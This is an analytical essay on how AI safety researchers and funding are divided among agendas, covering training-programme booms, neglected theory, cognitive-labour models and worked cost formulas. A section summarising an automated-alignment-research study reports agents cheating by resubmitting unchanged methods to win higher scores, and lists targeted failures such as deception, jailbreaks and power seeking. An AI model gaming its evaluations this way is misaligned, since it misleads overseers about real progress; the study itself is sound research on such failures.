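Mentors are harder to count. In summer 2023 MATS had 15 mentors for 60 scholars, or four scholars each. Its *Summer 2026* programme had 100 mentors for 120 fellows, which suggests mentors have become much less scarce. However, some mentors share projects, and a researcher who gives one fellow an hour a week may count the same as one who supervises four people closely. MATS still treats mentoring as a limit, and says that since 2022 it has tried to get as many people working in parallel as the supply of mentors and talented scholars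 allows. It accepts that slower, more careful growth would be wiser if advanced AI is a long way off.

A boom also produces mentors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who enter a small, fast-growing field can become some of its most experienced members "extremely fast". He has been in the field for only a few years and already supervises newcomers. But people tend to teach what they know, so the new mentors mostly train others in the method that was popular when they joined.

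For the same reason, the large number of SAE students takes little time away from the few people able to supervise work on agent foundations. Agendas that need similar skills do compete for mentors, though. A researcher who could supervise either an SAE project or a study of whether evaluations predict behaviour will have less time for the study when applicants keep asking for SAE projects.

Money moves between agendas more easily. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. For 120 fellows, that is $3.24 million before housing, travel and staff. About three-quarters of fellows then receive funding for another six to twelve months. *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant to ARENA of £817,200, or about $1 million, from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. These sums pay for work on many agendas, so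 any one boom accounts for only part of the cost.

A funder with a fixed budget could have given some of the money spent on newcomers to groups such as Jan Kulveit's in Prague, which struggled to raise money for theory. But budgets may not be fixed. If donors give more because interpretability is easy to understand, a boom can attract some of the money that supports its newcomers, and spending less on them wouldn't free up the same amount for theorists.

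### Entrants who stay too long

People who came for a method may keep working on it after it stops being useful, as Nanda warns in his guide. He describes the field as prone to fads that are very popular for about a year, until researchers discover their limits and move on. Newcomers learn from the published literature, so they often take up work that experienced people have dropped. By September 2025 he thought that small refinements of SAEs were at the tail end of such a fad, and his criticism covered papers he had worked on. A student who heard about SAEs in 2024 and spent several months learning the basics might have started publishing just as the returns were falling.

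Much of what that student learned is still useful. Researchers apply the same probes and experiments to emergent misalignment, and Nanda recommends SAEs for exploring odd behaviour when nobody knows what to look for. He also advises beginners to change direction at the end of each short sprint unless the project looks truly promising.

Programmes can also move people between research areas. One critic of MATS estimated that between a third and a half of the projects in an earlier cohort were on interpretability. He thought the field would have been meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept that balance, but it changed course. Entrants who depend on mentors for their topics will often switch areas when the programme chooses different mentors.

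Moving quickly between experiments may nonetheless be poor preparation for the neglected agendas that critics worry about most. Nanda tells beginners who have learned nothing in two hours to try another approach, and says it is fine to drop a problem after two or three dead ends. This is good advice for learning experimental work, but someone who applied it to eliciting latent knowledge would give up within a day. If a boom trains people to expect frequent results, it may strengthen the selection that Wentworth describes, although nobody seems to have measured this.

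Funding can also keep researchers on a method they would otherwise leave. One researcher wrote that they would have stopped chasing papers sooner if they hadn't depended on short-term grants, which reward visible progress. A MATS organiser agreed that newcomers shouldn't feel pushed to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years to explore without a six-month deadline. People with such support could leave a fading method without first showing results in another.

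### Preparing people for commercial laboratories

Some critics doubt that the new entrants benefit safety. In the 2024 debate, one argued that interpretability teaches young researchers more ordinary machine learning engineering than other alignment work does, so they can take it up knowing that well-paid jobs building more capable models will remain open to them. He thought that AI companies like to sponsor junior interpretability researchers because they know how to judge the work and expect some of the researchers to move to capabilities.

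A sceptic replied that entrants' motives are separate from companies' motives. He found it plausible that some people choose interpretability to build a career, but doubted that Google DeepMind supported Nanda's MATS stream in order to hire for capabilities. He thought Anthropic might have that motive when it hires junior interpretability researchers. Someone else suggested that the critic had cause and effect reversed, and that people with machine learning experience choose interpretability because it suits them. This would support the entry argument, since many of those people would have gone to work for AI companies anyway. Even two years spent on safety would then be a gain, unless the training also made them much better at capabilities work.

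MATS reports in a recruitment notice that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. That figure can include jobs on safety teams at AI companies. One stream description in MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme lists Anthropic, OpenAI and the non-profit Redwood Research as places where the stream's fellows often go on to work. People will judge the company jobs very differently depending on whether they think company safety teams do some of the most useful work or mostly make it easier to race.

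Accessibility may also affect how committed entrants are to safety. A beginner can do good interpretability work without having thought much about why advanced AI could be dangerous. One critic claimed that, by the end of recent MATS programmes, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Someone from MATS called this incorrect, and a person who polled one cohort found that a significant minority had pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on the subject. Someone else argued that people who understand the case for the danger are much less likely to take capabilities jobs. If that is right, a method that requires no prior concern about AI risk will bring in more people, but more of them will probably leave for capabilities jobs later.

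## The case that effort rightly followed tractable problems

Some defenders of the popular methods would see no mistake even if every researcher in a boom had come from another safety agenda. They accept that other agendas had fewer people, but think effort achieved more on the popular ones. The reviewer who described much of what Wentworth calls "streetlighting" as correct prioritisation admitted that it is sometimes a real problem, and that companies have incentives to think alignment is easy. But the reviewer read most of *The Field of AI Alignment* as a complaint, from someone who likes physics-style approaches, that the average alignment researcher has different taste.

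### Choosing the easier problem

Effective altruists often compare problems by multiplying three quantities, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines precisely. Importance is the benefit of solving each extra 1% of a problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that people solve when resources grow by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit of resources increases the total, which for researchers is simply one divided by the headcount. So

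value of one more researcher ∝ importance × tractability ÷ people already working on the problem.

If five people work on tiling agents, which is within Arb Research's guess of one to ten, and 500 work on the RLHF family, one more researcher is a 20% increase for tiling and a 0.2% increase for RLHF. If the two were equally important, RLHF would have to be more than 100 times as tractable to be the better choice for that researcher. The same article estimates that tractability spans only two or three orders of magnitude in practice, so a defender of RLHF would have to claim that the two agendas are far apart within that range. Compared with an agenda of 40 people, RLHF would need to be only about 12 times as tractable, which is much easier to believe. These comparisons assume that a 1% increase in people produces the same percentage of progress however small the agenda is.

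Some defenders also doubt that anyone can identify the hard problems well enough to aim at them. One reader pointed out that Wentworth's sources list different core problems, and that Christiano once published 27 points on which he disagreed with Yudkowsky. The reader concluded that most people's views of the problem must be wrong, and that someone who sticks to theirs may spend years on an irrelevant question. The reader also guessed that persisting too long had done about as much damage as streetlighting, citing agendas that leading researchers pursued in 2018 and that have seen little progress since.

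Another reader drew the opposite moral from Wentworth's story about Alice, who gives up on eliciting latent knowledge, and Bob, who continues with debate. The known objections to both approaches concern the worst case, and nobody has proved that a combination of imperfect solutions must fail. On this reading, Alice stopped at the first apparent obstacle, and Bob was right to continue.

A harsher critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought the field's biggest error was waiting too long to experiment on real models. The critic complained that the theory sometimes assumes unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world. Someone replied that machine learning theorists make the same simplifications, for example when they prove that a large enough neural network can approximate any function. The reply is partly fair, but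 machine learning researchers can also train a network and see whether it works, while agent foundations theorists cannot yet test their results on the systems that worry them.

### Comparing the field with an ideal one

Leo Gao argued that most work in any field is poor, and he accused Wentworth of a "nirvana fallacy", rejecting something real because it falls short of an ideal. He drew an analogy with AI capabilities research, where many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that had made no progress on real understanding. They were partly right about the shallowness, but the networks turned out to be on the path to much more capable systems. Gao also thought that at least 90% of the papers at a major machine learning conference contribute nothing to AGI, yet the field has advanced alarmingly fast.

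Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment even the most widely spread ideas are poor. Gao answered that this had also been true of capabilities research, where many academics disliked GPT-2 and hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

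This history shows that a field can reward the wrong work and still succeed, but it weakens the claim that effort rightly followed tractable problems. Scaling was unpopular, and if its few advocates had moved to the areas where most of their colleagues saw progress, the field would have lost its most important idea. The lesson may be that a small group working on an unpopular approach is very valuable, which is close to what people who worry about neglected agendas believe.

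Wentworth and Gao disagreed least about interpretability. Wentworth didn't count it as part of the "prosaic" work he was attacking, and said that with about ten times as much time as the world seems to have, it could plausibly handle the core problems. Gao then listed four other promising lines of research, including scalable oversight and the study of why neural networks generalise as they do. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI much smarter than people, although he later made an exception for one strand of the work on generalisation. Their dispute over those four is therefore about whether the work could ever apply to such systems, and measuring how quickly each agenda produces results won't settle it.

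Several people defended streetlighting as the ordinary method of science, in which researchers start with what they can solve and the important problems keep coming up until someone has the tools to solve them. They argued that if the hard parts need insights far beyond anyone's current reach, researchers have to start with the nearer steps. Wentworth's defender half agreed, but thought alignment was an exception because it has a deadline and depends on aspects of minds that nobody has yet conceived of. The deadline seems the stronger reason, since many sciences have had to invent new concepts, but few have had to finish by a date that someone else was bringing closer.

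### Sound methods and neglected theory

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel disagreed with the post, although he helped organise ILIAD, the theory conference that Wentworth holds up as a model for the field. He called Wentworth's dismissal of mainstream work unfair and uninformed, described SAEs as exciting, and called research on debate vitally important. He thought frightening demonstrations of model behaviour probably influence policy more than long conceptual essays do.

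He nonetheless believes that mathematical research programmes in alignment are neglected, tractable and important, and perhaps crucial. He allows that theory may arrive too late, or fail while the popular methods work, and he expects that if it succeeds, it will do so by engaging with ordinary systems. He also worries that blanket attacks on popular methods make it harder to win support for theory. He quotes the researcher Adam Shai, who said that people who disagree with the mainstream should show it by doing the work better.

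His position is consistent, because someone can think it was right for 50 people to work on SAEs and still think the fifty-first should work on agent foundations. One person who replied to him argued this explicitly, agreeing that experimental safety work is valuable but saying that an extra researcher would now add far more to theory, and that without theoretical progress the prospects would be poor however much experimental work people did.

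### Dividing researchers between methods

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) uses a case from chemistry to examine how a scientific community should divide its people among rival approaches, a question philosophers of science have studied since. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and by 1804 the theory was dead. Kitcher imagines that the evidence came to favor the rival theory at noon on 23 April 1787, and that every rational chemist changed sides at once. Each would have been right to believe the better theory, but if they had all also stopped working on the other one, the community would have had no insurance against being wrong. Which theory each chemist should believe is therefore a separate question from which theories the community should work on.

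Suppose that 20 researchers can choose between methods A and B, and that the field succeeds if either works. Method A has a 0.5 chance of success with ten people and 0.6 with twenty, while B has a 0.3 chance with ten. If the two succeed or fail independently, then

- all twenty on A: 0.6
- ten on each: 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65

The even split is better, even though A is the better method, because the second ten people add only 0.1 to A's chance of success. On B, they help in the half of cases where A fails, which adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Moving them to B would help as long as B's chance with ten people was above 0.2.

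Now suppose that B needs at least fifteen people to work at all. With ten people on each agenda, B achieves nothing and the chance of success is 0.5, so putting all twenty on A is better, at 0.6. Giving B fifteen people may not help either, because it leaves only five on A. If those five had a 0.3 chance of success and the fifteen had 0.4, the chance that at least one group succeeded would be 0.58, still below 0.6.

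Much of the dispute about booms depends on which of these cases the neglected agendas resemble. In the first, a few people on a small agenda make more difference than the last few in a crowd. In the second, they make no difference until enough others join, so a defender of tractability can grant that the small agenda matters and still advise each newcomer to stay away. The three-factor formula can't represent the second case, because it always gives a problem a higher score as its headcount approaches zero.

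The example also assumes that either success is enough. Wentworth's view is closer to one in which A deals with an easy part of alignment and B with the hard part, so the field needs both. Putting all twenty people on A then has no chance of solving the whole problem, while an even split has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 chance. The result also depends on whether A and B succeed independently. If either success is enough but B could succeed only when A does, the ten people on B would add nothing and the split would have a 0.5 chance. A second method helps when it works where the first fails, so another variant of the popular technique would add less than its own success rate suggests.

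### Whether incentives spread people out

Kitcher's most surprising claim is that scientists who want credit may divide themselves up better than scientists who simply join the likeliest theory, because each person's share of the credit is smaller on a crowded project. The example shows how fragile this is. If all 20 people work on A and share the credit for success equally, each has an expected credit of 0.6 ÷ 20 = 0.03. If each person on B adds 0.03 to its chances, the first person to move there also expects 0.03, so nobody has a reason to move, although the field would do better if ten people did. If the first five people on B had a combined 0.2 chance of success, each would expect 0.04 and some would move.

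Strevens (2003) showed in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that giving nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first allocates effort especially well where a second success adds little to the first. For example, a second proof of the same theorem is worth much less than the first. Alignment may not fit this condition, because developers can use several safeguards on the same model, and a second one is valuable if it catches what the first misses. The priority rule would then under-reward the second method. Romero (2017) adds in *Novelty versus Replicability* that Strevens's defence depends on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that evidence from studies of science itself gives reasons to doubt them.

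Kitcher and Strevens also assumed that scientists know how their colleagues are distributed and how likely each project is to succeed. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg reports that he and Ryan Muldoon got qualitatively different behaviour when they slightly weakened two key assumptions. Alignment researchers have rough headcounts at best, and they disagree widely about the chances of success. Weisberg and Muldoon had argued separately that researchers who seek out new approaches help the whole community, but *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor* traces that conclusion to errors in their analysis. So the models show when spreading out would help, but they give little reason to expect researchers to do it unprompted. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that institutions inside and outside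 science shape the distribution of effort, as do individual scientists' choices. In alignment, these institutions would include training programmes and grant-makers.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) gives a reason to keep some scientists working on a minority approach for a while, even when it looks worse. In his model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods and update their beliefs on their own results and those of connected colleagues. Unlike people in an informational cascade, they see evidence as well as choices, but they can still go wrong. If everyone is connected, an early run of bad luck with the better method can persuade the whole community to drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections learn more slowly but settle on the better method more often. Strong initial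 opinions have a similar effect, although a community with both strong opinions and few connections may fail to agree in any reasonable time.

Zollman's example was stomach ulcers. A large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. Choosing agendas by tractability has the same weakness, because once researchers leave an agenda, they stop producing evidence about whether it is tractable.

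Keeping a small group on each unpopular agenda until the evidence is better may not show which agendas are good, because a group too small to make progress will report failure either way. Arb Research's four outputs in a year on tiling agents are as consistent with a promising problem that has too few people as with a dead end.

### Automating the work that has a score

Tractable safety problems tend to have a clear measure of success, which also makes them the easiest to hand to AI agents. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far agents could get, in a paper titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. That title describes the work better than the original, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

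They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code, for example to make sure that it didn't use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests:

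gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

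The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these closed 26% to 96% of the gap. In every case, the leading method also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long costs roughly $130 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, plus the cost of the chips. A researcher working the full eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

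The comparison was uneven, though, because the agents could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while the researchers could not revise theirs. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals averaged 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues prefer to treat the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people build the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

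The agents also herded. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers. Scores kept rising while the range of ideas stayed flat or narrowed, which suggests that crowding does little harm when quick tests show what works. In one run on sycophancy, agents that could read each other's results closed 23.3% of the gap, compared with 17.1% for those that couldn't. A single run is weak evidence, but Zollman's warning about too much communication seems to matter less when agents can try again within an hour.

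All of this depends on having a test to optimize for. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The researchers also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In a separate trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit that covered only the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

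### People and the work that has no score

If agents can do scored work for a tenth of the price, the case for assigning another person to it weakens. That person becomes relatively more useful on work that agents can't be trusted to do, and some of that work becomes more valuable than it was before. Agents that search for fixes need tests, and someone has to decide whether those tests measure anything important. With more automation, a flawed test would misdirect hundreds of attempts instead of a few, so good evaluation science becomes more useful.

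In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from an earlier experiment, in which agents beat human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. They wrote that alignment has far more promising directions than people to pursue them, so the hours researchers spend on well-specified problems leave less time for the others.

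*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains which work will be hardest to hand over to AI. It separates crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One is deciding whether success on a test is evidence of how a far more capable system will behave. Another is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. Training agents on human approval would teach them to make the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper also counts dividing resources among research directions as a task of this kind, so automated researchers can't be expected to settle the argument about neglected agendas soon.

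A defender of tractability can argue that the earlier crowd on popular problems may have built what the agents now use. The agents drew heavily on published methods, and in one run, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. A critic could reply that if agents can now do such work cheaply, doing it by hand in 2023 brought forward results that would soon have been available anyway. That reply is much stronger for minor refinements than for the tests and basic techniques, without which the agents would have had little to search.

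The defender can also argue that automation will reach the neglected agendas. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of experimental work on scalable oversight and on how models generalise. Wen and colleagues had already turned one question about supervision into a problem that can be scored. On this view, people should keep making vague problems measurable, which is itself tractable work, and then let AI agents take over. Agent foundations could also benefit, because checking a proof is a well-defined task, although choosing which definitions of agency or trust are worth proving things about is not.

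The weak point in this plan is the order of the steps. To get reliable help with fuzzy work, developers need either agents whose good behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, or better ways to supervise agents. Bowkis and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, think existing schemes such as debate may not be enough, because these have no good way to handle pieces of evidence that share the same errors. If they are right, people can't leave that part of scalable oversight for agents to solve later, since they would need the solution to trust the agents' answer.

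## How to calculate the cost of herding

The cost of a boom depends on the alternative it is compared with. Defenders usually compare it with no boom, while critics often compare it with training programmes or funders steering the same newcomers to an agenda that needed them more.

People who fund recruitment tend to use the no-boom comparison. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety almost doubles their own lifetime impact. That is right if the friend would otherwise have done nothing for safety. Her argument covers recruitment in general, but defenders of accessible methods rely on the same comparison.

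Steering is a realistic alternative, at least for the larger programmes. MATS chooses its mentors first and then picks scholars to suit them, so the choice of mentors largely determines what the scholars work on. In the cohort that *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes, 52% of scholars' presentations featured interpretability. MATS reasoned that a programme of about 60 people, in a field of about 500 technical researchers, could accidentally shift the field by backing too many mentors of one kind, so it planned to reduce interpretability's share.

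### The boom, no boom and steering

Take one boom method and one neglected agenda, and let

- N = the number of people who enter through the boom
- d = the share of them who would otherwise have worked on the neglected agenda
- m = the value of one researcher in the boom method
- k = the value of one well-suited researcher in the neglected agenda
- f = how well these entrants suit the neglected agenda, from 0 to 1
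- r = the share who would stay in the field if someone steered them there

The totals are then

- boom: N × m
- no boom: N × d × f × k
- steering: N × r × f × k

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 100 people enter, that m = 1 and k = 4, and that the entrants would be half as good in the neglected agenda as people well suited to it (f = 0.5). Suppose also that 20% of them would have worked on that agenda without the boom, and that 70% would stay if steered to it. The boom gives 100, no boom gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 40, and steering gives 100 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 4 = 140. The boom therefore produced 60 more than no boom but 40 less than steering would have, so a defender and a critic of the boom can each cite a correct figure.

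If f is 0.1 instead, the boom still gives 100, but no boom gives 8 and steering gives 28, so the boom has no cost in either comparison.

The boom and no boom are equally good when N × m = N × d × f × k, which means

d = m / (f × k).

In the first example the break-even share is 1 / (0.5 × 4) = 0.5, so the boom did harm only if more than half of its entrants were displaced researchers. With f = 0.1 the break-even share is 2.5. A share can't exceed 1, so in that case the boom did no harm, however many people it displaced. The same threshold applies when comparing steering with the boom: steering is better only if r, the share of entrants who would stay, is more than m / (f × k). N cancels out of the threshold, so it affects the size of the gain or loss but not whether there is a gain or a loss.

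An average value of f can be misleading because f varies between people. The people who would have chosen the neglected agenda anyway probably suit it better than the others do. If f is 0.9 for those 20 people, the total without a boom is 72 instead of 40, so the boom added only 28. Variation also matters for steering, because a sensible programme would steer only some entrants. Suppose f averages 0.1, but ten of the 100 people have f = 0.8 and the rest have f close to 0. Steering only those ten gives 10 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 4 = 22.4, compared with the 10 they would have produced in the boom. The total rises from 100 to about 112, so the boom had a small cost that a calculation using the average would miss.

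In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth complains that the field recruited the wrong people. This fits neither comparison well, because it amounts to claiming that typical entrants have a very low f. With k = 4, only 25 recruits with f = 1 would match all 100 boom entrants. So if 25 such people would have come, he could be right about the loss even in the example where the other two comparisons show none.

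### Why a small agenda might be worth more per person

The ratio k/m has so far come from nowhere. The usual argument for a high ratio is that the first people in an area solve its easiest problems, leaving harder ones for those who come later. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls a precise version of this the law of logarithmic returns. If n is the total work put into an area, its benefits are roughly

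B = A × ln(n) + constant,

where A reflects how important the area is. One more unit of work then adds A/n. For two agendas of equal importance, with 10 people on one and 150 on the other, an extra researcher is worth 150/10 = 15 times as much on the smaller one. The three-factor formula of effective altruism divides by headcount in the same way.

Cotton-Barratt derives the law by assuming that the difficulty of problems ranges over several orders of magnitude, with about as many problems at each, and that harder problems are as valuable on average as easier ones. Solving everything at one level of difficulty then takes about ten times as much work as the level below but yields roughly the same benefit. So every tenfold increase in total work adds about the same benefit as the last, and the same is true of every doubling. He also modelled researchers who can't tell which problems are easy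 and work on all of them at once. With 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, the marginal return after 1,000 units of work was about a quarter of the return after 200, fairly close to the fifth that the law predicts.

Cotton-Barratt's evidence comes from other fields. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady rate even as resources grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though Cotton-Barratt notes that running out of easy discoveries may not be the only reason.

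The 15 to 1 ratio may be too high for alignment. One study found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones, judging by the number of first-rate contributors. If returns follow √n, marginal value falls as 1/√n, and the ratio drops from 15 to √15, or about 4. Alignment is a young field, so 4 may be closer. The choice of ratio matters because with k/m = 15, even the poorly suited entrants with f = 0.1 would produce 100 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 15 = 105 if steered, slightly more than the boom.

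The law also concerns all the work done so far, which headcounts don't measure. Ten people who have worked on agent foundations for fifteen years and 150 people who have worked on a new method for one year have each put in 150 researcher-years. If the two areas are equally important, the next year of work is worth the same in both. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out a standard economic model that keeps the effects of crowding and of past work apart:

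growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology reached so far (not the importance term above), I is current research effort and θ is a constant. If β is positive, progress gets harder as A rises. The exponent λ describes crowding at a given moment. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 0.5, it raises the rate only about 1.4 times, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. A boom may be wasteful because λ is low, even when much remains to be discovered with the method, while a small, old agenda may have used up its easy problems without ever being crowded.

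Wentworth and others think that the hardest alignment problems are also the most valuable, which breaks the assumption that difficulty and benefit are unrelated. Early work on such an agenda might achieve little, while later work achieves a lot. Similarly, AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* says that a growing research organisation may become more efficient up to some size and less efficient beyond it, so an agenda below critical mass can have a lower marginal value than 1/n implies. Cotton-Barratt excludes areas where one discovery matters far more than the rest, although he argues that expected returns are often logarithmic for a single problem of unknown difficulty too. An agenda's value also depends on which other agendas people are pursuing. MATS says that what a mentor adds to its programme depends on which other mentors it has already chosen, and the value of a researcher who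 checks whether everyone else's tests work likewise depends on what the others are doing.

Logarithmic returns also undermine the example's constant k. Seventy people can't all be worth four each in an agenda that had only ten to begin with. Suppose that the neglected agenda starts with 10 people and the boom method with 40, that the two are equally important and equally old, and that A = 40 for both, which reproduces m = 1 and k = 4 for the first arrival. The value that newcomers add is then 40 × ln(size after ÷ size before), where each steered person counts for f = 0.5:

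- boom: 40 × ln(140/40) ≈ 50
- no boom: 40 × ln(20/10) ≈ 28
- steering everyone: 40 × ln(45/10) ≈ 60

The boom's total is now only 10 below the total from steering everyone, instead of 40 below. A programme would do better still by steering about 55 people and leaving 45 in the boom method, for a total of about 73. On these numbers, the critic is right that too many people joined the boom, but the best plan still leaves almost half of the people in it.

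### The mentors' time

Entrants also take up the time of experienced researchers. Let c be the value of the work that mentors give up for each entrant. The totals become N × (m − c) for the boom, N × d × (f × k − c) for no boom and N × (r × f × k − c) for steering. A mentor who spends two hours a week on an entrant for a year gives up about a twentieth of that year's work, so if the mentor's whole year is worth 8, c is 0.4. With constant m and k, the boom then gives 60, no boom gives 32 and steering gives 100. The boom's gain over no boom shrinks from 60 to 28, and the boom still falls 40 short of steering.

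Mentors' time may be worth more in the neglected agenda, for the same reason that other researchers' time is. If a mentor's year there is worth 16, then c is 0.8 on the steering side and steering gives 60, the same as the boom. A critic who thinks k is high should therefore expect mentoring to take up valuable time in the neglected agenda as well.

There is reasonable evidence that c is positive. When MATS surveyed its mentors for winter 2023–24, 95% said that time spent on an additional scholar would have come out of the time for their own projects. However, mentors also listed progress on those projects among the benefits of mentoring, so the first few scholars may slow them only slightly. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*,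 a review of about three years of posts on hiring, also found a strong supply of young technical researchers and a shortage of people to mentor them.

If mentors have a fixed number of places, d must also include the applicants whom boom entrants kept out. MATS has described the applicants it narrowly rejects as "generally quite talented". Suppose 15 people, besides the 20 displaced researchers, would have worked on the neglected agenda with the same fit if boom entrants hadn't taken their places. Leaving out mentoring costs, the total without a boom is then 35 × 0.5 × 4 = 70, and the boom's gain falls from 60 to 30.

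### What delay costs when time is short

The formulas so far give the value of a steady state, but people need time to learn, and safety research may have a deadline. Let T be the number of years in which the work can still make a difference, and treat m and k as values per year. If an entrant needs a years of preparation for the boom method and b years for the neglected agenda, then

- boom: N × m × (T − a)
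- steering: N × r × f × k × (T − b)

Suppose that interpretability takes three months to learn and evaluation science takes six. With the original numbers, steering people to evaluation science gives 140 × (T − 0.5) and the boom gives 100 × (T − 0.25), so steering is better if more than about 13 months remain. If agent foundations takes two years to learn, steering people there is better only if more than about six years and five months remain, even on the generous assumption that f is still 0.5.

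This makes a late correction worth less than an early one. While plenty of time remains, programmes lose 140 − 100 = 40 for each year they wait before steering. If ten years were left at the start and the programmes waited four, moving people to agent foundations would no longer be worthwhile. Some work also has stages that people must complete in order. An agenda with four year-long stages can't finish in three years however many researchers join, so the field could lose the whole result to an early boom even if everyone moved across afterwards.

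Toby Ord, a philosopher who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute, calls this serial depth and counts it as a reason to start research early, though he was least sure of its size. He also gives a strong reason to wait, which is that people see distant risks poorly. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because it may address the wrong problem or others may do it anyway. But efforts to improve the field's direction or bring in more people benefit from an early start, and he suggested that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work.

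A boom can be worth more than steering if it attracts more researchers to the field. In the original example, if each boom entrant attracted on average half of another equally useful researcher, and steered entrants attracted nobody, the boom would be worth 150 and steering 140. But Ord was writing when surveyed experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The benefits of growth take time to arrive, so a shorter T weakens the case for growth as well as the case for waiting.

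Some people think that many newcomers will now arrive too late to help with research. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected AI to overtake top human experts in 2028, and guessed that about half of those starting in the following year would always be worse than AI systems at research. Halving the entrants' output affects the boom and steering in proportion, but the cost of mentoring them stays the same. With c = 0.4, the boom now gives 100 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 10 and no boom gives 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12, so the boom is now slightly harmful. Someone replied that most of the impact of AI safety work doesn't come from research, which would make all of these totals a poor measure. Answering a separate question about short timelines, someone else wrote that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved.

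Nobody knows T, and the logarithmic law is a reason to take short values of it seriously. Ord credits Cotton-Barratt with the point that if the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each of them matters more. Ord's more recent *Broad Timelines* argues that the evidence can't settle the date and that the field should plan its work as a portfolio. Someone who gives equal chances to three years and twelve has an average of seven and a half, which is long enough to favour steering people to agent foundations. But if T turns out to be three years, those people will have produced 140, compared with the 275 the boom would have produced, which is a reason to steer only some of them.

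### Known numbers and guesses

Programmes know how many people they admit and how many mentors they have, so N is fairly well known for a single cohort. Estimates for a whole boom are much rougher because many people learn a method on their own.

Researchers could estimate d, r and c. MATS already asks scholars what they would otherwise have done, which is evidence for d, and tracing people whose programmes moved them to another agenda would provide evidence for r. For c, mentors can record their hours, although valuing those hours takes judgement. Estimating f is harder because people who switch agendas usually differ from those who don't, but a programme could give the same entrants a short project in each area and compare the results.

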